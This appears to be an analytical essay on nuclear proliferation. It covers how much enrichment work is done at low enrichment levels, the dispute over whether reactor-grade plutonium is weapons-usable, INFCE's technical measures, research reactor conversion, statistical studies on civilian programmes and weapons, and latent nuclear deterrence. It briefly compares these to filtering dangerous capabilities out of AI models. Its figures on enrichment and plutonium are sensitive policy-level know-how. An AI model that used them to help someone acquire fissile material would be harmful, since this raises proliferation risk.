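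The last two columns make different assumptions about the uranium left over from the final enrichment step. The lower figures assume that the operator strips it down to 0.3% uranium-235 again. The higher figures assume that the operator stops at 0.711% and reuses it as natural uranium, which saves work. In both cases, enriching uranium to power-station grade takes at least two-thirds of the total enrichment work.

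Published figures agree. Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) uses slightly different inputs and a target of 93%, and gives 202 units per kilogram. By its calculation, 71% of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 5% enrichment, and 97% by 60%, the level Iran had reached. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a graphic from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, also gives a share of about 70% for 5% enrichment.

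Most of the work of enriching uranium happens at the start, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If the plant kept all 7 uranium-235 atoms, it would have to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4% enrichment, leaving 168. At 20% only 28 would be left, and at 90% about one. In practice, some uranium-235 is lost in the waste.

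Fuelling a power station also takes far more enrichment work than making a bomb. By Holdren's figures, one large reactor needs about 146,000 units of this work a year, enough to make more than 700 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium. Iran's entire enrichment capacity before the 2025 strikes was too small to fuel its one power reactor, but more than enough for weapons. Limiting the size of a country's enrichment plants therefore can't leave it able to fuel its reactors but unable to make bombs.

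### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

Plutonium was harder to denature than uranium, because ordinary reactor fuel yields no isotope that spoils plutonium for weapons the way uranium-238 spoils uranium. Fuel stays in a power reactor for years, so other isotopes build up alongside plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 makes up 50–60% of the plutonium in typical spent fuel from power reactors and usually more than 90% of weapon-grade plutonium, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, a chapter by Friess, Kütt and colleagues in the 2025 yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. For decades some in the nuclear industry hoped that this difference made power-station plutonium unusable for weapons.

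The official US position is that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a weapon, although some are less convenient than others. The department considered the disadvantage of reactor-grade material to be mainly the extra difficulty of design, fabrication and handling. Friess and colleagues also consider it usable, even in a first-generation weapon. In a 1977 speech, the US nuclear regulator Victor Gilinsky complained about an "old notion, recently revived" that it was unsuitable. The speech is excerpted in *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection from the Canadian campaign group CCNR.

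The physicist Alexander DeVolpi argues in *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that alarmists have exaggerated the danger of reactor-grade plutonium and that circumstantial evidence points to serious difficulties in using it for weapons, though he admits that public information can't settle the matter. Probably the best evidence for his view is that in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium to weapon-grade, as the department acknowledged in its 1997 statement. It would hardly have considered this if the two were equally good for weapons.

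But a preference for better material is weak evidence that the worse material is useless. Much of the dispute is between people asking whether a government *would* choose reactor-grade plutonium for weapons and people asking whether it *could* use it. Separability depends on the second question, and the official answer is that it could. The main barrier is then the need for a reprocessing plant, which disappears once the plutonium has been separated. At the beginning of 2024 the world had about 565 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which only about 140 tonnes were in weapons or available for them. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owned 44.5 tonnes, most of it stored in France and the United Kingdom.

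### The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation

By the late 1970s several countries were planning to recycle plutonium on a large scale, and there were many technical proposals for keeping it out of weapons. One was CIVEX, a reprocessing method designed never to produce pure plutonium. The Heritage Foundation's *CIVEX Fuel Cycle* (1978) called it "the solution to nuclear proliferation" in its title.

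The Carter administration, which had deferred commercial reprocessing at home, proposed that governments study the whole question together. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* (Skjoldebrand, 1980), written by the IAEA's coordinator for the project, describes the resulting study. Forty countries attended the first conference in October 1977, and 66 had joined by the end in February 1980. Eight working groups held 134 meetings. The Evaluation was a technical study rather than a negotiation, so it made no policy recommendations and its results were not binding.

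The working groups looked at ten technical measures. Besides denaturing, these included co-processing, which keeps plutonium mixed with uranium throughout; spiking, which adds radioactive material to make the fuel dangerous to handle; and co-location, which puts sensitive plants on one site so that less material has to be transported. Hanrahan (1980), in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, a memo for the US nuclear regulator, reports that technical measures had "a powerful influence" on the risk of theft but only a limited one on the risk of proliferation. The Evaluation concluded that safeguards were more important than technical measures, and that institutional arrangements, such as multinational ownership of fuel plants, might be too.

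This makes sense because a thief who steals spiked fuel has to handle it without a shielded plant, while a government that runs the plant already has the shielding, the chemists and as much time as it likes. The government can therefore reverse most of what the designers did.

The American engineering study *Proliferation resistance design of a plutonium cycle* estimated that its measures would add less than 2% to a facility's total cost for design and less than 2% for equipment, so cost was not the main obstacle. Even after this work, its designers called the concepts only "plausible".

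The Evaluation deserves some caution. Japan and Britain, which both had reprocessing industries to protect, chaired the group on reprocessing. A White House scorecard, the *INFCE Status Report* (1979), said the study came "close to saying all fuel cycles are equal" and relied on greatly exaggerated forecasts. The Evaluation expected 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries by 2000, but the whole world had only about 350. The forecasts mattered because rapid growth would have made uranium scarce, and scarce uranium was the best argument for breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they use. The forecasts therefore made the removal cost of giving up plutonium look much higher than it turned out to be.

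The Evaluation also judged that modifying a low-enriched uranium plant to make highly enriched uranium would be extremely difficult. That judgment was more reasonable for the enormous gaseous diffusion plants of the time than for the centrifuges that replaced them.

Its more useful finding was that countries could leave reprocessing out. They could store spent fuel safely for a long time, disposing of it without reprocessing looked realistic, and recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money at best. A parallel study by the US Department of Energy, which Hanrahan quotes, found that this "once-through" cycle involves no directly weapons-usable material at any stage. Omitting the reprocessing plant, rather than redesigning it, came closer than anything else to a technical fix for nuclear power, although the cycle still required enrichment.

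### Converting research reactors

The clearest engineering success was a smaller one, involving research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments, making medical isotopes and treating silicon for electronics. Many of those built before 1980 ran on highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), and some used weapons-grade material. The uranium was an obvious target for theft because universities and hospitals don't guard their buildings as heavily as military bases do.

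The United States had also helped create the problem. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), it first offered other countries reactors with fuel enriched to 20% in 1955. In 1958 it began exporting highly enriched fuel, mainly to improve performance. In 1978 it started a programme to convert the reactors back, and the Evaluation supported the goal of enrichment to 20% or less.

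The choice of 20% enrichment was a compromise between two dangers. Lower enrichment makes the fresh fuel less useful for weapons, but it also puts more uranium-238 in the reactor, which leaves more plutonium in the spent fuel. A 40-megawatt reactor running on natural uranium makes about 8 kg of plutonium a year, while a similar one running on weapons-grade uranium makes less than 100 grams. The combined risk is lowest at around 20%.

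Converting a reactor without losing neutrons requires denser fuel, because roughly the same amount of uranium-235, plus all the extra uranium-238, has to fit into the same space. A fuel developed in the 1980s was good enough for many reactors. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports that operators converted 71 reactors between 1978 and 2020, and that almost 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium had left research sites by then with the IAEA's help. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) counts 111 reactors, including some that shut down. Shutdowns remove the risk, but only conversions are evidence that reactors can keep their benefits without the dangerous fuel.

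The remaining reactors are harder to deal with. In 2005 the US programme planned to deal with 105 reactors by 2014. By 2014 its list had grown to 200 and the deadline had moved to 2035. Dalton (2016) reports in *HEU ‘Minimisation Programme’ Is Needed On Worldwide Scale, Says Report* that 74 civilian research reactors still used or held highly enriched uranium, or planned to use it. More than 40% of the world's total were in Russia, where NEI Magazine reports that some obstacles were not technical.

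Belgium's BR2 reactor makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, which hospitals need to diagnose heart disease and cancer. *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026) reports that, after a decade of work, BR2's operators have asked to convert it to lower-enriched fuel and hope for approval in 2027. Munich's FRM II reactor still runs on highly enriched fuel. The French company Framatome has made the first full-size test plates of a much denser fuel for its conversion, but irradiation tests are not due until 2028 (World Nuclear News, *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion*, 2026).

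This effort mostly did not extend to naval reactors. *HEU Fuel Cycle Inventories and Progress on Global Minimization* (2008) estimates that ships and submarines used more than 3,100 kg of highly enriched uranium in a year, compared with about 750 kg for research reactors.

Conversion to 20% enriched fuel protects well against thieves and against governments without an enrichment plant. It protects much less against a government that has one, because about 90% of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade has already been done. The National Academies warn that such a government could do the rest very quickly, even in a small secret plant.

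### Why the production step was harder to change

Research reactors could switch fuels because their users wanted highly enriched uranium only for the neutrons it produced, and most reactors could produce neutrons another way at a modest cost. Electricity companies could similarly give up recycled plutonium and lose very little.

Enrichment is different because the separated isotope is the product, and nobody has found a way to build a centrifuge that can only make reactor fuel. Countries can avoid owning an enrichment plant by buying fuel abroad, but someone else still has to run one. The nearest AI counterpart is data filtering. Its success depends largely on whether dangerous knowledge can be removed while keeping the useful capability, as with a research reactor's fuel, or is inseparable from it, as with enrichment.

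The National Nuclear Security Administration's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) announces help for American companies that want to design reactors that produce less plutonium without losing performance. But the same agency is supplying uranium enriched to between 5% and 20% for a new generation of small reactors, and brought 1.7 tonnes from Japan in March 2026. This fuel is harder to use in a bomb than the 90% enriched uranium it replaces in research reactors, but easier to use in one than the 5% enriched uranium used in power stations. Regulators treat everything below 20% as unsuitable for direct use in weapons, but Friess and colleagues write that, in theory, uranium enriched above 10% could make a practical weapon.

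## Do civilian nuclear programmes lead to weapons?

Engineering alone can't show how often civilian nuclear programmes lead to weapons, because a country that could misuse a nuclear plant may never want to. Political scientists have therefore studied the question using statistics on the dozens of countries that have built reactors or fuel plants. Countries that got foreign help with enrichment or reprocessing were several times more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but countries that built power stations were not clearly more likely even to pursue them.

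In 2011, Sagan wrote in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that scholars still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian power programmes relate to acquiring weapons. The data have since improved. But by one count only 17 countries have sought nuclear weapons since 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity, so every result here depends on few cases.

### Who built fuel plants, and why

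Fuhrmann and Tkach's figure of 31 latent states comes from their Nuclear Latency dataset, which lists every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could find from 1939 to 2012. They searched only the 69 countries that had run a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to build either kind of plant. They checked trade journals, an IAEA database and other published sources, country by country. They listed a plant only if they had at least two independent sources for it, and most plants had five or more. They ruled a country out only when at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant.

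They found 241 plants, although the total depends on their counting rules. They include any plant where construction started, even if it never ran. They count a plant twice if it changed technology, as a Siberian complex did when it switched from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges, or if it moved, as when Iran shifted its enrichment work from Tehran to Natanz. About 40% of the plants were laboratories, and the rest were split evenly between pilot and commercial plants. The number in operation peaked in 1987, when 22 countries were running 99 plants.

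Fuhrmann and Tkach classed a plant as military if it belonged to a weapons programme, if its purpose was to make bomb material, or if the armed forces helped build or run it. About 60% of the plants met that definition. Of the 31 countries, 22 built at least one military plant and 21 built at least one plant in secret. The 22 include the ten countries that acquired weapons. The other 12 built fuel plants at least partly for military reasons but did not acquire weapons.

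These figures show that most countries with fuel plants had some military interest in at least one of them. This undermines the common view that countries build a civilian fuel industry first and later decide to seek weapons. A simple correlation between fuel plants and weapons is therefore weak evidence that the plants *cause* countries to want weapons, since the desire for weapons often came first.

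The military share is somewhat uncertain and could be too low or too high. Secret plants may be missing from the list, and Fuhrmann and Tkach think any missing ones are most likely recent and military. But a plant can count as military just because the armed forces helped to build it. Hedging does not count as a military purpose, so Japan's plants are listed as civilian.

### Studies that find a link

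*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) makes the broadest claim of a link, finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. It draws on more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes. The finding applied even to help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research or power reactor. Fuhrmann argues that skills and equipment lower the expected cost of a weapons programme, so a government under threat becomes more willing to start one. The publisher's summary of the article concludes that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

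Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) reports a similar result for technical aid from the IAEA, whose inspectors are supposed to prevent proliferation. Countries that received the agency's aid on the fuel cycle were more likely to proliferate.

Jo and Gartzke measured what countries could do for themselves by scoring each from 0 to 7, with a point for each of seven resources: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists, explosives and electronics specialists, nitric acid production and electricity. They split proliferation into two stages, running a weapons programme and possessing weapons, because in practice a programme has always had to come first. Countries with higher scores were more likely to proliferate. But the score leaves out fuel plants, so the result is better evidence for the role of industrial and scientific development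 than for the role of nuclear latency.

The largest effect comes from a much narrower kind of help. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) counted assistance as sensitive only if a government helped with building a weapon, supplied a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Help with reactors did not count. He found 12 recipients between 1945 and 2000.

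Kroenig's data cover 156 countries and 5,901 country-years (one country observed for one year). He used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a country without the bomb acquires it in a given year. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, he found that sensitive assistance raised that risk by 711%, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%, or a little over fourfold. The first figure may be higher partly because countries already trying to build a bomb were the ones that sought help.

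Such help might matter so much because the recipient skips years of trial and error, and may have a working capability before other governments realise what is happening. Israel, for example, had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor in 1958. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israelis watch French tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon.

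Still, the eightfold estimate rests on China, Israel and Pakistan, the only three recipients that acquired weapons in the period. Kroenig acknowledges in a note that the result stops being statistically significant if any two of them are left out. He also combines different kinds of help. His table lists a weapon design among the assistance given to Israel, Pakistan and Libya. Of the nine countries listed as receiving help only with fuel plants, only China had a bomb by 2000, and North Korea followed in 2006. So the study supports the view that sensitive technology is dangerous, but it can't separate the effect of a fuel plant from that of a bomb design.

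### Miller's test of power reactors

None of these studies directly examines whether a country that builds nuclear power stations becomes more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Miller did so in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction, and as pursuing weapons if it took an important step towards them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use.

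By that standard, 28 countries had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons from 1954 onwards, ten had an energy programme at some point during that pursuit, but only five of the ten (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) started the energy programme first. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating eleven months after its weapons programme started.

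Miller then compared how often countries with and without reactors started a weapons programme in a given year, from 1954 to 2000:

| | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| At least one power reactor running | 0.17% | 592 |
| None running or being built | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| At least one running or being built | 0.51% | 780 |

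In the first comparison, the rate is slightly lower in countries with reactors. In the second, it is more than twice as high in countries that were running or building one. The p-value for this gap is 0.10, meaning that if reactors made no difference, chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in ten. Researchers usually look for a probability below one in twenty.

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which might make them better able to build weapons anyway. To account for this, Miller ran nine regression models, combining three measures of energy programmes (a reactor operating or under construction, a reactor operating, and the number of reactors operating) with three sets of controls. The first set controlled only for the passage of time. The second added national income and industrial capacity, and the third added political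 conditions such as rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers and trade.

None of the nine models showed a statistically significant effect at the usual threshold, and in seven the estimated effect was negative. The strongest positive result came from the model with the broadest measure of energy programmes and no economic controls. Controlling for income and industrial capacity reduced the odds ratio to 1.4, meaning that a country with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme. In the same model, the odds ratio for industrial capacity was 7.24. The result without these controls also depended heavily on Iran, whose reactor project had stalled when its weapons programme began. Excluding Iran raised the p-value from 0.09 to 0.26.

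Miller left cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty out of his main models because controlling for them might have hidden a real effect. If reactors lead to weapons by bringing in foreign know-how, for example, controlling for that know-how would make the reactors look harmless. His results held when he used other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, and when he looked only at the years after 1968.

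He also asked whether an energy programme helps a country that is already trying to build a bomb. Four of the nine countries with energy programmes succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without them (China, Israel and North Korea). Those rates, 44% and 37.5%, are practically the same given such small numbers. North Korea is hard to classify, because an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there before its first nuclear test. If North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, the rates become 50% and 28.5%. This is closer to the conventional view, but the difference is still far from statistically significant. Two other lists of weapons programmes also show no consistent advantage for countries with energy programmes.

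### How much can fifteen cases show?

Miller admits that his tests have low statistical power and could easily miss a real effect, because so few countries ever start a weapons programme. His yearly rates are based on only 15 starts. The 0.17% rate for countries with operating reactors comes from a single start in 592 country-years. If Pakistan's reactor had come on line a year or so earlier, there would have been two starts, and the rate would have been 0.34%, higher than the rate for countries without reactors.

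The broader measure gives four starts in 780 country-years, compared with 11 in 5,418. Before any controls, a rough 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 8, so the raw figures are consistent with a small protective effect, no effect, or a very large increase in risk.

Miller replies that a hidden danger should produce large positive estimates with wide margins of error, whereas most of his estimates are small and negative. This is only partly convincing, because six of the seven negative estimates come from models of operating reactors, where a single weapons programme start provides nearly all the information about countries with such reactors. The broader measure is more informative, and its estimate was positive until he added the political controls. Power reactors probably do not have an effect anywhere near as strong as the old warnings implied, but a moderate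 effect remains possible. Miller's finding that industrial capacity matters far more than power reactors seems more reliable, and Kroenig also found industrial capacity to be a very strong predictor.

Reverse causation is another problem. A government that already wants a bomb may start an energy programme to train its scientists or to explain its purchases abroad. Energy and weapons programmes would then appear together even if having reactors never led a government to seek weapons. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors only after starting their weapons programmes. Miller reduces this problem by measuring reactors in one year and the start of a weapons programme in the next, but a one-year gap can't rule out reverse causation because governments plan nuclear projects many years ahead.

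The same problem affects the studies of foreign help. Kroenig tried to correct for it by matching recipients with similar countries that had received nothing, and the estimated effect grew to roughly thirteenfold. But he could match only on things he could measure, such as income and rivalries, and not on how badly a government wanted a bomb.

Later work with the Nuclear Latency dataset suggests that threats from other countries are one source of that demand. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney, 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, tested whether countries build fuel plants in response to their neighbours. In many of its models, a country with a nuclear-armed neighbour was more likely to become latent itself. Having a neighbour with a commercial-scale fuel plant also seemed to raise the chance, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. If countries do respond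 to threats in this way, a dangerous neighbour may lead a country both to build fuel plants and to seek weapons, so the two would be correlated even if the plants did nothing to encourage a weapons programme.

### Why a reactor might hold a country back

Energy programmes do give countries skills useful for building weapons. Miller proposes two political restraints to explain why these skills don't lead to more weapons programmes. Both restraints result largely from efforts by governments that worried about proliferation from the start.

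An energy programme attracts attention. The country buys equipment from foreign firms, through which intelligence agencies can learn about the programme. The agencies can also watch its reactors and research centres, and its suppliers usually insist on inspections. A government that wants to avoid notice may therefore do better without an energy programme. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme in Iraq and thought that progress towards a bomb would depend on Iraq getting a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead pursued uranium enrichment, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

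To test this, Miller used 60 declassified US intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 14.8% of the time when the country had a nuclear energy programme, and 51.5% of the time when it did not. He also found that the United States imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which a country pursued weapons with an energy programme, and in 8.9% of the years in which a country pursued them without one.

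However, an energy programme seems to have made American intelligence analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate. They overestimated 48.1% of the time when a country had an energy programme, against 15.2% when it did not. About 37% of assessments were correct in the first group and 33% in the second. Suspicion may be enough to deter a government that fears sanctions, but it also means that some governments will face pressure over weapons they are nowhere near building. The sample includes only assessments the US government chose to release, so it may leave out some of the more embarrassing failures.

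The other restraint is that sanctions hurt more when a country depends on nuclear trade. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that relies on imported fuel could lose much of its electricity if it were caught building a bomb. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting argued for accepting American demands over Taiwan's nuclear work, because nuclear power would soon supply half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

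Sweden ended up in a similar position, even though it had designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and a cheaper design would have needed American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. Using the programme for weapons would therefore have put the country's energy plans at risk. Security guarantees, public opinion and other factors also mattered in such countries. Miller concedes that these countries are easy cases for his theory because all were friendly with the United States.

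The second restraint was weak in the four countries that built weapons alongside energy programmes. France faced no American sanctions. The United States penalised India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but later waived the sanctions when it had other priorities. South African leaders thought that giving up the bomb would not end sanctions, since these were also a response to apartheid. India, Pakistan and South Africa had used their energy programmes to justify fuel plants that later made bomb material, as the conventional view predicts.

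If Miller is right, nuclear power does carry a technical danger, but politics has offset it. The near-zero effect would then apply to a period when the United States dominated the nuclear trade and was willing to use its position. By 2017, American companies had won export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide. Miller thinks Washington could use other kinds of pressure instead, such as limiting access to its financial system, but he does not regard this as guaranteed.

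### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are lined up by what they counted:

| Study | Civilian activity or capacity | Link with weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuhrmann | Cooperation agreements of all kinds, including training and reactors | Positive |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle | Positive |
| Jo and Gartzke | Score for seven industrial and scientific resources | Positive |
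| Kroenig, main result | Foreign help with fuel plants, bomb material or bomb design | Positive, about eightfold |
| Kroenig, additional test | Foreign help with building a research or power reactor | Negative, significant in some models |
| Miller | Power reactors operating or under construction | No clear link |

Fuhrmann and Miller differ mainly over countries that signed agreements about nuclear power but did not start building a power reactor in the period covered. Miller lists 24 of these countries in Fuhrmann's data. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also among the seven that, by Miller's count, pursued weapons without an energy programme. If one of these five signed its agreement before it pursued weapons, it supports both Fuhrmann's argument that civilian cooperation leads to weapons and Miller's argument that power stations do not.

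Miller's measure is better for deciding whether to let a country have a power station. Fuhrmann's covers more kinds of help, but an agreement may reflect a government's ambitions as much as cause them, and signing one doesn't prove that any technology changed hands.

The evidence on reactors still conflicts. Fuhrmann found that supplying them raised the risk of proliferation, whereas Kroenig found that countries that received help building them were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. Kroenig suggests that this may reflect the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries give up the bomb in return for civilian technology. Another possibility is that suppliers mostly sold reactors to countries that had little interest in weapons. Neither study can settle the question, but together with Miller's they make it hard to argue that reactors are a major cause of proliferation.

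The only very large effect in these studies comes from help with fuel plants and weapons. Energy programmes may also contribute indirectly, by giving countries a reason to own fuel plants. Of the 21 countries that built such plants without acquiring weapons, 15 had energy programmes. Counting only the countries that acquired weapons therefore understates how far civilian nuclear power has spread the ability to make them, because a country can get much closer to a weapon and still be counted as a success.

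The nuclear record thus supports rules aimed at particular components rather than suspicion of all nuclear technology. The same approach may work less well for AI. In both Kroenig's and Miller's models, one of the strongest predictors of proliferation was industrial capacity, measured by steel production and electricity, which nobody could ban to prevent a bomb. If an AI model's offensive ability likewise comes mostly from general skill at reasoning and programming, removing a few dangerous components will achieve less than it did with nuclear power, and prevention will depend more on politics.

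## States that stay close to a weapon without building one

About two-thirds of the countries that built enrichment or reprocessing plants never acquired nuclear weapons. Some of them had no interest in a bomb. Others seem to have stopped on purpose once they could build one fairly quickly, because they wanted the option without the sanctions and arms races that a bomb would bring.

### Hedging as a strategy

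In the 1960s, pessimists predicted dozens of nuclear-armed states. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, credits the much smaller number mostly to a political climate that the United States created. But he also argues that some governments neither built a bomb nor gave up the idea. He calls this hedging, and defines it as keeping, or at least appearing to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years, using their own technical capacity. Appearances count because a state can benefit from an option that others merely believe it has.

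*Iran's Nuclear Programme* tries to make this definition testable, and describes hedging as "nuclear latency with intent". Governments rarely admit this intent, so the article recommends looking at three kinds of evidence: the technical record (such as undeclared sites, or plants that a civilian programme doesn't need), what a government tells its own public, and how it explains itself to other governments. Mistakes are still likely. North Korea, for example, froze the declared parts of its programme for long periods, and its drive for a bomb became clear only over many years.

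Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* predicts what kind of hedger a state will be. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out the three kinds, and MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Narang's examples:

- **Technical hedging.** A state with no acute security threat develops relevant technology and leaves the question of weapons open. Argentina and Brazil did this.
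- **Insurance hedging.** A state faces an acute threat, but a great power has formally promised to protect it. It shortens the time it would need to build a bomb in case the protector leaves. Japan and Germany are the examples.
- **Hard hedging.** A state faces an acute threat without such a promise, but its politicians don't agree that it should have a bomb. Sweden and Switzerland were in this position.

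In Narang's theory, a state that faces a threat, lacks a protector and has political agreement stops hedging and tries to build a weapon. Shaw's main objection is that Narang studied only countries that had explored the weapons option. The theory therefore can't explain why other countries with a lot of nuclear technology never considered a bomb. Anyone hoping to separate the civilian technology from the weapon would most like to understand those countries.

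### How an unbuilt bomb could deter

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways a state without a bomb might still deter an opponent. It can threaten to build one if the opponent does something it dislikes, as Gamal Abdel Nasser did in 1961 when he declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. It can threaten to build a bomb during a war and then use it. Or it can leave the opponent unsure whether it already has one. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander Norman Schwarzkopf worried that Iraq might have a crude bomb. Iraq had started a crash programme after invading Kuwait and hoped to finish by April. The coalition attacked in February anyway, so the case doesn't show that such doubt can deter an attack.

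The obvious weakness is delay. A simple inequality captures Fuhrmann's reasoning. An attacker holds back only if

p · dᵗ · C > B

where B is what it expects to gain, C is the cost of the punishment, p is the probability that the punishment comes, t is the delay in years, and d is the weight it gives to a cost one year away compared with the same cost today. If d is 0.8, for example, a three-year delay roughly halves the weight of the punishment. Delay also lowers p, because the attacker has time to bomb the nuclear plants or win the war. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and a latent state in that position would probably lose before it had a weapon.

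Fuhrmann identifies two further problems. Building a bomb has downsides for the state that does it, so others may not believe its threat to build one. A nervous rival may also attack first. He concludes that latency can deter only if the stakes are high, the state already has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, and it convinces others that it isn't racing for a bomb.

The last condition is also central to bargaining, because a threat works only if the target expects to be left alone once it complies. Tristan Volpe, who later developed the theory of the dead zone with Vaynman, applied this to states that use the prospect of a bomb to win concessions from the United States. In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), he argues that there is a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A state with hardly any nuclear technology can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while a state that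 has almost finished one can't credibly promise to stop.

Some governments have clearly thought about latency this way. A secret 1978 document from Brazil's National Security Council, quoted by Fuhrmann, said that latency "increases the political, economic bargaining power of the country". Whitlark and Mehta report that West Germany used its latency to bargain hard with the United States over what it would get in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

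### Does hedging pay?

Latent deterrence doesn't necessarily work just because leaders believe in it. Fuhrmann and Tkach introduced their dataset in 2015 and reported preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely than other states to be targets of militarised disputes, in which another country threatens, displays or uses force.

Two years later, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) tested a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes with a different research design. It reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". Mehta and Whitlark expected latency to do Iran more harm than good, a forecast that looks sound after the air strikes of 2025.

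Fuhrmann responds that both studies asked whether latency works on average, when it should help some states and hurt others. In his later book he therefore separated states that were racing for a bomb from those whose programmes showed restraint. In one test, he measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He compared how this changed after one state gained an enrichment or reprocessing capability with how it changed in similar pairs where neither did. The rivals' positions became 8–12% more similar over at least the next six years when the newly latent state was restrained, and 10–32% less similar when it was racing for a bomb.

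The book's chapter *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024) extends the analysis to fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. Restrained latent states had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually hosted more American troops. Latent states without restraint deterred conflict much less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

This is a sensible way to reconcile the earlier results, but it depends on a variable that is hard to measure. Fuhrmann coded restraint from the latent state's actions, whereas deterrence depends on what its rivals believed. He acknowledges that officials in the same country often disagree about another state's intentions, and he now regards his statistics as secondary to his case studies. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Whitlark and Mehta found that alliances, long-standing rivalries and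 economic capacity drive states towards latency, while energy needs generally do not. A worsening threat might lead an ally to build a fuel plant and Washington to send troops, even if the plant did not influence Washington's decision.

Other evidence suggests that latency attracts American attention. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to states with openly declared, laboratory-scale fuel plants. The United States may be rewarding latency, or trying to gain influence over these states before their nuclear programs advance.

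In an early essay quoted by Fuhrmann, the former US official Christopher Ford wrote that existing weapons must surely "trump merely potential weapons". By 2024 Ford accepted that latency gives some states at least some deterrent, and cited as evidence President Biden's opposition to an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites. Biden's opposition is weak evidence, since a president has many other reasons to avoid a war in the Middle East. Ford still doubts that a world in which everyone relied on unbuilt weapons would be stable.

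Latency probably helps states bargain with a protector more reliably than it protects them from an enemy. It is a poor substitute for a bomb against a quick invasion. Fuhrmann himself says that a state fearing such an invasion would need to be within days of having a weapon.

### India: a peaceful reactor and a "peaceful" explosion

India got its first plutonium from a reactor that other countries gave it for research. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply the 40-megawatt reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States provided its heavy water. Both required India to use their contributions for peaceful purposes, but neither insisted on international inspections. The reactor ran on natural uranium, which is good for making plutonium, and in the mid-1960s India opened its own reprocessing plant at Trombay to extract the plutonium. Officially, the plant was there to supply a later generation of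 power reactors. India did plan to build those reactors, and would have needed the plant to fuel them.
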